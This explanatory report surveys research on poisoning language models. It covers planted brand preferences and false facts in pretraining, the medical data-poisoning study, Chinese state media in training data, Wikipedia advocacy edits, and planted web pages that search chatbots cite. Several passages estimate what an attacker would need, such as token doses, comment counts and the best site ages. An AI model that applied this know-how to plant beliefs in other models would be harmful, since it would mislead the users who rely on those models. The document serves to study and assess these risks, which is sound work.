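A model rarely drops a fact all at once, so researchers look at the probabilities it assigns to competing answers. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, use the difference between two log-likelihoods:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A positive value means that the model prefers the true answer and a negative value that it prefers the false one. With made-up probabilities for the capital of France, and natural logarithms, the measure might move like this:

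| Stage of training | p(Paris) | p(Marseille) | ΔLL | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any false text | 0.60 | 0.03 | +3.00 | Paris |
| After some false text | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.12 | Paris |
| After more false text | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.29 | Marseille |

Most of the damage occurs between the first two rows, but a test that records only the preferred answer would miss it. The measure compares only two answers, so a model can assign Marseille a higher probability than Paris and still be most likely to write something else. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. Some researchers therefore use the average log probability per token.

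### Planting a preference between brands

The first experiments to plant beliefs during pretraining appeared in 2024. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. The planted text was short dialogues in which an assistant always gave the same wrong or biased answer to a comparison, such as that HP printers are better than Epson's or that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The dialogues covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. After instruction tuning and a further round of training on preferred answers, the models still tended to favour the planted answers when new questions raised the same comparisons.

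A share of 0.1% is a large amount of text. It comes to 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if one training run included all 100. The paper also reports a persistent effect at 0.001%, but only for a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues considered it practical for an attacker to poison 0.1% of a training set because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's at the time, and well-timed edits could have altered about 6.5% of Wikipedia. But Wikipedia supplies only about 0.04% of the training text for Olmo 3, so the same edits would now reach about 0.0026% of it, well below 0.1%.

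Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments survive filtering, and also tested how the surviving comments change a model. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, the researchers wrote 60 questions with biased answers, planted 40 of them repeatedly and kept 20 for testing. A model's score is how often its answers to the test questions favour the same company as the planted text.

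An untouched 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 52.5%, close to indifference. Planted text changed the score as follows:

| Planted share of training text | Change before instruction tuning | Change after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

With 100 times as much planted text, the effect before tuning was less than twice as large, and the effect after tuning was almost the same. After tuning, the middle dose had a slightly larger effect than the largest one, which suggests that differences this small are partly noise. Tuning on general chat and safety examples, none of which contained planted text, suppressed most of the bias. Smaller models kept more of it. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model retained 40% of its shift, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model retained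 14%.

The form of the text also mattered. Those results come from exchanges labelled "User" and "Assistant", which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also tested the text without the labels, so that it read more like an ordinary comment. The largest model shifted by 18.2 points before tuning, but after tuning it scored 0.3 points below the untouched model. So the comments an agency could disguise most easily had no measurable effect on the finished assistant, even at the highest dose.

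This is the closest published match to the kettle campaign, but it measures a preference between brands rather than a factual claim. If a model has no initial preference between Citroën and Renault, new text has little earlier training to override.

### Overwriting facts the model already knows

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka tested facts with a definite answer, such as that hockey players hit a puck, which the false text replaced with a ball. They took four finished Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them on true and false statements about 52 facts, written as news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and so on. Only the proportion of false statements varied:

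| False share of the statements | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract applies the figure of over 55% to any share of false training text from 50% up, but the results support it only from 90%. When the text was split evenly between true and false, the models gave false answers about a third of the time, so their earlier training still had some influence. When the answer about a fact flipped, it tended to do so abruptly after a long period of little change. The share of unclear answers stayed roughly constant, so the models did not become more hesitant.

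The extra training used only statements about the 52 facts, and it damaged the models in other ways. When asked to justify a false answer, they gave coherent reasons at first but later repeated themselves. In a normal training run, a false claim about hockey would appear alongside every page that mentions a puck, and would rarely make up close to half of the text on the subject. The 10% row is therefore more relevant to a planted claim about something well known, and some of the 5–9% in that row may be ordinary error.

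Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B using 40,000 documents per claim, and also tested smaller numbers. Belief in a claim usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 1 to 5 million tokens, though blatant falsehoods needed more. The probability that the model assigned to a false claim before this training was a good predictor of how well the claim would take hold. For claims about events after the model's original training data ended, that data contained no contradicting text. The same is true of breaking news and newly released products.

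Attributing a claim to famous institutions instead of invented ones made no clear difference, but stating it directly and consistently helped considerably. When the claim was plausible, repeating a small set of documents many times worked about as well as writing new ones. But these documents came last in training and made up half of the text in that final round, so they might have much less effect if they were scattered through trillions of tokens.

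In another experiment, reported in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, with 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents about each. They wanted the model to treat any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt as its own knowledge, so they tested it on 80 other false facts that it had not been trained on, supplied in the tag. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test whether a few documents about a false fact can make a model assert that fact.

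Without this training, the model asserted a fact from its prompt without mentioning the prompt in 8% of answers. The rate rose to 21% after training with one document per fact, 28% with 100 documents and 32% with 500. These figures show how easily a model learns to present something in its prompt as its own knowledge, not how many documents it takes to change a belief.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried three learning rates, which control how far each example moves the model's parameters. At the two higher rates the model came to believe false facts even without the tag, but at the lowest rate it did not. Whether the same documents change a model's beliefs can therefore depend on the learning rate, which an outsider planting false text neither knows nor controls.

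### The medical study

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical text in a popular training dataset. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the dataset raised harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The review doesn't specify whether the 4.8% is a relative increase or percentage points.

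The study counted harmful passages about medicine rather than reversals of one chosen fact, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the weak effects on well-known facts. Some medical topics also have much less competing text than others. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in the Pile, an open training dataset. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. A false claim about one drug may therefore face hardly any more competing text than a false claim about a kettle.

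### Changed answers, mostly unchanged decisions

A model that learns to name the wrong capital might still use the right one when a task depends on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, tested this with eight models of up to 48 billion parameters. They continued training each model on text that included 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained a matched copy of each model on text with true statements in the same positions.

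The models then answered questions in a game called Guess the Capital. A simple program tries to find a country's capital among eight cities by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. It then picks the city that best fits the answers. One wrong answer can't change the result, so the program picks Berlin only if several answers favour it. The program never changes, so any change in its picks must come from the model.

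| Model | Preferred the false capital when asked directly | Game picks of the false capital, after true and after false training | Game accuracy, after true and after false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% and 21.3% | 56.5% and 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% and 5.6% | 88.7% and 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% and 4.9% | 91.4% and 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% and 6.8% | 84.7% and 79.2% |
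| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% and 2.8% | 95.8% and 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% and 13.4% | 88.1% and 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% and 2.7% | 99.4% and 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% and 6.4% | 84.2% and 78.9% |

Answers to direct questions suggested an almost complete change of belief, but picks of the false capital rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Accuracy often fell by more than that. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points while picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3, because a mixture of answers, some fitting Paris and others Berlin, can lead the program to pick a third city.

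The opposite mismatch also occurred. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models each still gave the true capital a higher likelihood in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 such games with the next larger model. In the smallest model, the true capital's average lead in these cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-likelihood per token, much like the second row of the Paris example.

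The models were trained on a great deal of false text. In the two smallest models, for which the paper gives the proportions, false statements made up about 35% of the training text at 1,000 statements per country. The statements used only five sentence patterns, which may explain why the falsehood hardly affected anything beyond answers to direct questions. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents made little difference to direct answers but greatly improved how well a false belief carried over to other tasks. The gap between answers and decisions could therefore be narrower for a campaign that published varied articles.

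### Repairing a planted fact

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to correct the false capitals in Qwen models. When they continued training on text that left out the affected countries, answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 of 165. Training on the correct statements worked much better by the usual test, with the models again preferring the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons.

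However, when false statements had replaced the true ones in training, the repaired models got only 10.8% of games right, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never read the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. The repaired models picked the false capitals in only 25 of 825 games, so a hidden preference for those capitals does not explain the errors. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost random. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, as they would on the real web, accuracy after the repair was 82.7%. The failure comes from three training runs with an artificial setup, so it is better treated as a reason to test repairs than as a forecast.

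### The story that outlived its number

The second part of the study used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. The police had actually announced that 183 people had faced legal action, including cautions, and that 24 of them had been charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

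Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. They trained other copies on corrected posts or unrelated text, then asked three copies of each kind 12 questions about the fires. The copies trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on unrelated text. Thirteen of the 15 assertions were in answers to the ten questions that didn't mention arson. The claim was most common in answers to requests for a public briefing, appearing in seven of nine.

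Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the false figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the answers.

To find out which part of the posts did the damage, the researchers wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately:

| Wording of the passages | Number in the passages | Answers that asserted arson arrests | Answers that gave 183 |
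|---|---|---|---|
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 24 | 0% | 0% |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 183 | 0% | 41.7% |
| Arrests for arson | 24 | 58.3% | 0% |
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The model could learn the false story and the false number independently. Each row is based on 12 answers from three training runs, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast in wording appeared in every run.

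The original posts still affected the models' answers after the models had mostly stopped repeating the false number, 183. Between an early and a late point in training, models that had read those posts went from answering 183 in 22 of 48 replies to 3 of 48. The researchers also checked each reply against two cut-offs, 50 and 100, as an official might when deciding whether a problem is large. The true count is 24, so a number above either cut-off gave a wrong verdict. Wrong verdicts rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96, because the models had mostly moved from 183 to other large numbers. The posts did not cause all of these errors, since models that had read unrelated text also ended with 68 wrong verdicts.

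When the prompt included an accurate account of the legal categories, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers tested. This is encouraging for chatbots that search the web, provided the pages they find are accurate. The bushfire study covers one claim and one small model, but it used only about 4,500 tokens of false text, which is much closer to that of a real campaign on an obscure subject than the amount in the capital experiment. However, the model was trained on that text in a short run of 256,000 tokens, rather than among trillions.

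### Number of documents or share of the text

The backdoor experiments suggest that the number of planted documents determines the outcome, while the puck experiment suggests that the ratio of false to true statements does. Both results make sense if the effect depends on the planted text's share of the training text on the same subject. For a trigger phrase, that share is 100% however large the training set becomes, so only the number of planted documents can make a difference. For the capital of France, a larger training set also brings more pages about Paris, so more false text must be planted to keep the same share. The larger set may bring almost no additional pages about the kettle.

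None of these experiments tests this explanation directly. Churina and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so raising the false share also raised the number of false statements.

The brand experiment allows a partial check, although Graf and colleagues don't make it themselves. Because their larger models read more text, a small share in a large model can equal a bigger share in a small one. The table pairs results with similar amounts of planted text but a tenfold difference in share:

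| Planted tokens | Smaller model, larger share | Larger model, smaller share | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | 709 million, 0.001% | +9.5 and +11.1 | +5.5 and +1.5 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | +16.0 and +11.2 | +5.3 and +2.3 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 709 million, 0.01% | +18.6 and +17.6 | +7.4 and +2.7 |
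| About 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | +20.1 and +18.7 | +5.6 and +3.3 |

Before instruction tuning, the amount of planted text predicts the shift fairly well in three of the four rows, even though the shares differ widely. One would expect this if few web pages directly compare these companies. After tuning, the larger model shifts less in every row, but the table can't show whether this is because of its size or the smaller share of planted text.

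The share of training data that is corrupt does seem to determine how much a model degrades overall. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when a fraction of its training data is corrupt, and finds that the damage approximately follows a power law in that fraction. Making a model worse at everything therefore takes more corrupt text as the training set grows, but changing what it states about one product, such as a kettle, may not.

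### How many comments it would take

The lowest dose in the brand experiment was 0.001% of the largest model's 52 billion training tokens, or about 520,000 tokens. Comments in the filtering study averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so we estimate that this dose equals about 10,000 comments of that length in the finished training set.

At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, software would have to try about 8 million randomly chosen pages to get that many comments through. It would find a comment section on about 260,000 of them. A modern training set can be far larger, with almost six trillion tokens in the case of Olmo 3, and the effort then depends on whether number or share governs:

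| Assumption | Planted tokens | Comments in the training set | Comments posted | Pages tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number governs, at any size of training set | 520,000 | 10,000 | 260,000 | 8 million |
| The share governs, with six trillion tokens | 60 million | 1.2 million | 30 million | 900 million |
| The model needs as much text as in the Llama 3.3 70B experiment | 1–5 million | 20,000–100,000 | 500,000–2.5 million | 15–75 million |

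An organised spam operation could produce the amount of text in the first row, but probably not the amount in the second. The gain would be small in either case. In the experiment, this dose shifted the finished 1.3-billion-parameter model's choice between two brands by 2.3 points, and the text was in a format that is easy to filter.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the inclusion probability, which is a rough guide. Writing the text is a minor expense. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for roughly $80, and estimate that a cheaper model would have cost $16.

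A sentence on Wikipedia is far more likely to reach a training set than a comment, but nobody could insert thousands of sentences there about one kettle. Wikipedia would suit a claim that needs little repetition because almost nothing contradicts it. Someone who owns websites can publish a claim there instead of in comment sections, though varied pages about the claim are more useful than many copies of the same story.

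### From small models to large ones

Almost all of these experiments used models far smaller than those behind popular chatbots, and the evidence on how model size matters is mixed. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which should make false claims easier to plant. Souly and colleagues suggest this may be one reason extra clean text did not protect their largest models. In the puck experiment, the largest model gave the most false answers. In the brand experiment, however, larger models lost more of the planted bias during instruction tuning. In the capitals game, the effect on decisions shrank with size among the three Qwen2.5 models, but Gemma-2-9B did worse than several smaller models from other families.

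The timing of the false text probably matters at least as much as the model's size. The puck, capitals and bushfire experiments took finished models and trained them further on false text, with no later training to dilute it. This reasonably approximates updating a model with new web pages, but it overstates the effect the same text would have if it were scattered through years of crawled data. The brand experiments mixed the planted text into pretraining from the start, which is more realistic, but they tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

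Commercial assistants also go through much longer and more varied later training than the model in the brand experiment, which was tuned on conversation data. If tuning suppresses planted preferences in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, heavier tuning may well suppress them further, although no published experiment has measured this in a leading commercial model. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test this by planting harmless behaviours in their own training data at several doses and checking which ones remain in the finished model. Only a company that trains such models could do this at full scale.

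## Traces of real state media and Wikipedia campaigns in language models

The experiments with brands and invented facts mostly used text that researchers wrote themselves. Two studies from 2026 instead examine text that real organisations published, namely Chinese state media and a volunteer group's edits to Wikipedia. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without that text to see what changes, so both studies rely on less direct evidence.

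### Chinese state media in training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, which Nature published in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies. They provide different kinds of evidence:

| Study | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open training collection for state text | Direct count |
| 2 | Asked commercial models to complete phrases from state text | Indirect sign that the models were trained on it |
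| 3 | Trained a small model on additional state text | Causal, for that model |
| 4 and 5 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Causal for the language of the question, correlational for state media |
| 6 | Compared 37 countries by press freedom | Correlational |

The researchers use "state-coordinated media" to mean articles that the Chinese government scripted or selected. They had about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

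The first study searched for this material in the 189 million Chinese-language pages of CulturaX, a training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched, meaning they shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3% to 24%.

Official wording had evidently spread far beyond the outlets that first published it. Only 12% of matching pages came from a known government or news site, and most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a fiction library.

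The paper reports that the matching pages outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for both by wording, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state text, gave five models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced something close to the rest. They did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web pages.

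Some of these phrases were slogans, such as a call to "enhance the Four Consciousnesses", which a model could have learned from any page that repeated them. The models also reproduced some randomly chosen passages from scripted articles, which is better evidence that the articles were in the training data.

### A small model trained on scripted news

Only the third study changed what a model was trained on. Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese text, and continued pretraining separate copies on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, or on general Chinese web text. They then gave all the copies the same instruction tuning in English. Each copy answered 144 questions about China, and the researchers used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of a copy that had received only the instruction tuning.

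After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the total was no more than 3.3 million tokens, about as much text as Slocum and colleagues needed to implant one false claim. The other two kinds of text also made the model more favourable to the government, but by less. Comparing scripted news with other state-controlled news matters most, because it separates the effect of scripting from that of Chinese news in general.

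The 80% measures only how often an answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer answer counts the same as one that declares China a democracy. The researchers also urge caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* because the scripted news came late in training. The result held up in Llama 3.1 8B, but instruction tuning in Chinese weakened it. Later tuning also removed much of the planted preference in the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues.

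The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese and carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. If state media had influenced commercial models in the same way, those models should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. They saw both answers in one language, so they couldn't tell which was the translation. For 70 questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance. A larger audit, with language models as judges, found the same pattern in all four models tested, with rates from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for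 Claude 3 Opus.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with 952 questions that real people had asked a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and the difference remained. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language chatbot conversations in their source concerned Chinese politics. In about half of those, the user asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, so a slanted answer could reach people who never used the chatbot.

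These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they don't show why. State media could be responsible. Chinese people with no connection to the government may also write more warmly about their country than foreigners do, and censorship removes criticism that others would have written. Developers may also tune their models less thoroughly in Chinese. The third study makes the state media explanation plausible, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from state media.

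A developer's own choices can also have a large effect. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered 99% of the questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did, in both languages. DeepSeek operates under Chinese regulation, so its training data are only one possible cause.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that most text in the language probably comes from that country. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in both the national language and English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government and institutions. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

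The pattern held when Spanish replaced English, and it mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China, so the models were not simply more positive in certain languages. But countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from others in wealth and in how much text they have online. Only six of the 37 countries were in the lowest category for press freedom, so one or two unusual countries could affect the result a lot.

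Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated several of the studies on newer models. Press freedom and favourable answers had a correlation of −0.89, and every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. The newer models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also completed far more state phrases, but some of the increase may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, a matching passage could appear anywhere in the output, and the models were told to continue the text without comment. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model is more reliable.

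### When independent publishers leave

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from two open training collections, FineWeb and FineWeb2. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets' share of the English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

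Most of this change came from the loss of independent pages. State media of every kind fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%, which gives these approximate shares of the whole collection:

| Outlets | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government-controlled | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Li and colleagues attribute the steep fall since 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers. The exact figures also depend on how outlets are classified. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, so Voice of America counts as controlled throughout, although its parent agency moved into that category only in 2025. With 2022 labels, the controlled share rose from 33% to 82%.

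State media supplied a larger share of pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. Controlled outlets accounted for nearly 60% of those pages in both languages. State media supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages, but this figure is based on web addresses and so misses official text copied onto other sites.

The researchers also gave models state media articles before asking them about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media was used. The shift was strongest with English-language articles, which are mainly aimed at foreigners.

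### Control of the press and campaigns from outside

A government that controls the press can increase its share of the text on a subject by publishing more pages or by removing pages that contradict it. Suppose 100 pages about a protest follow the official account and 300 contradict it, so the official account makes up 25%. If the government publishes another 100 pages, its share rises to 40%. If it instead removes 200 of the contradicting pages, its share rises to 50%.

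The Pravda network can only add pages, while the administrators who captured Croatian Wikipedia could also delete text, but only on one site. China's government has had much wider control for decades, and newspapers, officials and ordinary websites repeat its wording. Results from China are therefore poor evidence that an outside campaign would work, even one that publishes millions of articles. Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been unintentional, but they worry that governments will now pursue it deliberately.

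### Animal-welfare edits on Wikipedia

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a loose group of volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) examined 125 of the group's edits across 115 articles and described the edits as factual and within Wikipedia's rules. They used three methods, all with Llama models of 1 or 8 billion parameters.

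The first method compares gradients, which show how a model's parameters would have to change for it to predict a given text better. If a document and a question would require similar changes, training on the document will probably help the model answer the question. The researchers paired 36 animal-welfare sections with other sections of the same articles, such as company histories, and calculated the gradients in Llama 3.1 8B. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the animal-welfare sections made up 68% of the five highest-scoring documents, compared with 50% expected by chance. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, they made up 52%.

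This is to be expected, since a section about cage-free eggs should have more in common with a question about them than a company history does. The method also works on documents that weren't in a model's training data, so the scores don't show that Llama was originally trained on the edits.

The second method estimates how much worse a model's predictions would be if one document were missing from its training. Brazilek and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on 118 passages from the group's edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages, then traced each passage's influence back through the training run. They repeated this with the passages in five different orders. The ten most influential passages for animal-welfare questions all came from the group's edits every time, compared with four to six of the ten for the other questions. The most influential edits tended to contain specific, dated facts,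 such as a restaurant chain's commitment to phase out eggs from caged hens.

This is better evidence of cause and effect, at least within a small training run. But the comparison passages were about unrelated subjects, so a news report or a company statement about animal welfare might have had just as much influence. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to compare against such text to separate the effect of the group's framing from the effect of the subject.

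For the third method, they trained one copy of the 1-billion-parameter model on the group's text and another on the random passages, then measured perplexity. Lower values mean better predictions:

| Model | Perplexity on the group's text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the group's text | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random Wikipedia text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

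The model trained on the group's text predicted that text 32% better than the other copy did. The paper's abstract calls the test text "held-out", meaning the model had not trained on it, but the methods section describes training on all 118 passages and then testing on the same two sets. A model usually gets better at predicting text it has just trained on, and the random passages produced a similar advantage of 29%.

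None of these methods measured how a model answers questions. A model may get better at predicting a sentence about caged hens without mentioning them in an answer about a supermarket. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, yet conclude that the 125 edits "have already shaped" how leading models handle animal welfare.

### Have leading models already changed?

The conclusion starts from a reasonable point. Leading developers train on Wikipedia, so their models have probably seen many of the edits. The harder question is whether the edits make a difference among trillions of other tokens. Brazilek and colleagues compare a training set of 15 trillion tokens with an assumed one trillion for their small model. They also assume that a developer gives Wikipedia three times its natural weight and repeats it three times:

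15 ÷ (3 × 3) ≈ 1.7

They estimate that the influence of the edits is only two to five times weaker in a leading model than in their experiments.

But they measured that influence in a short training run in which the edits supplied half of the passages, not in a run of one trillion tokens. If each edit is about 300 tokens long, all 125 come to 37,500 tokens. Even with the ninefold boost for Wikipedia, they would make up about one part in 44 million of 15 trillion tokens, a share about 22 million times smaller than in the short run.

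A few sentences could matter despite their small overall share if hardly anyone else has written about the subject. But Brazilek and colleagues also argue that news reports and press releases reinforce the edits by repeating the same facts. If so, a model could have learned those facts without Wikipedia, and the edits probably added little. Wikipedia also doesn't always get a boost in training, and it got none in the first stage of Olmo 3's training.

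The researchers also have an interest in the result. They disclose ties to animal-welfare organisations, Gnauck belongs to the group that made the edits, and the paper recommends Wikipedia editing to other advocates as a cheap way to influence AI. This is a good reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't make their measurements wrong. Someone could train two small models from scratch on data that differs only in these articles, with the versions from before the edits for one model and the edited versions for the other, and compare their answers. It would be cheaper to ask existing models about companies whose articles the group edited and about similar companies it left alone. A difference in how often the answers mention animal welfare would suggest that the edits had an effect, though the companies might also differ in how much press coverage they receive.

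### True but selective text

Suppose the agency hired against Brennick gives up on the nickel claim and instead adds a true, well-sourced sentence to Brennick's article saying that the company recalled 200 kettles because of loose handles. A competitor recalled 5,000 kettles for the same fault, but nobody adds that to its article. A chatbot trained on both articles might mention only Brennick's recall. Its answer would be true but would still give the shopper the wrong idea about which brand is more reliable.

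Checks for false statements don't catch this. A training filter that rates factual accuracy would keep the sentence, and a Wikipedia volunteer who checked the source would find that it supports the claim. An accuracy test that scored each of the chatbot's statements separately would also miss the problem. To detect it, researchers would have to measure how often the chatbot mentions recalls for each brand and compare that with the brand's actual recall record.

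Selective additions can also make an article more balanced if it previously left out something important. One commenter on *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, an online summary of the study, objected that Wikipedia isn't supposed to be a propaganda tool. A defender of the edits argued that the article on Assured Food Standards, a farm certification scheme, gives readers a fuller picture by including the record of animal abuse on certified farms. Commenters also disagreed about whether Wikipedia's ban on recruiting people to influence its decisions could apply to the group. Unlike the covert campaigns on Wikipedia, the group shared its editing records with the researchers, but the paper doesn't say whether members disclose their affiliation when they edit.

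The Chinese audits also measured slant rather than falsehood. Judges chose the more favourable of two answers, which could be accurate, selective or false. Researchers would have to check the individual claims in a model's answers to find out how often state media lead it to assert something untrue.

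## How planted pages change the answers of chatbots that search the web

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a claim from a page published the day before. For this to happen, the search engine has to index the page, match it to one of the chatbot's searches and rank it well. The chatbot then has to select the page and use its claim over those on other pages. It may repeat the claim without citing the page.

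A planted page can fail at any stage, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each stage. If, for illustration, a page had an 80% chance of passing each of the first five stages, it would change the answer about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Many laboratory experiments skip the early stages, so their success rates are higher than a real campaign could expect.

### From the search index to the answer

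In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues tested whether chatbots would use pages planted on the live web. They made up 56 topics or claims on which they could find little or nothing online, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and published one page about each. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Of the 504 answers, 156 (31%) used the planted page or linked to it. These were free versions running older models such as GPT-5.2, so the exact rates may have changed.

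The choice of website mattered most. Pages on a site more than six years old appeared in 56% of answers, and pages on new sites that the researchers submitted to Google appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that they left for search engines to discover appeared in none of 135 answers, probably because no search engine had indexed them.

Chatbots can start citing a new page within days. Liu, Hong and colleagues (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026) posted articles about an invented concept and queried ten chatbots every day. Doubao, ByteDance's Chinese chatbot, cited an article after one day, and ChatGPT did so after three to five. The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing them four days later.

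The user's question also has to lead the chatbot to the planted page. Guerra and colleagues assumed that users had already heard the invented term or claim, and put it in every question. If a parent asked which supplements are safe for children, the chatbot would probably never reach a page about an invented supplement. The 31% therefore applies only to people who ask about the planted topic, and somebody has to get them to ask. This is easier for the agency in the kettle example, because shoppers already know the name Brennick.

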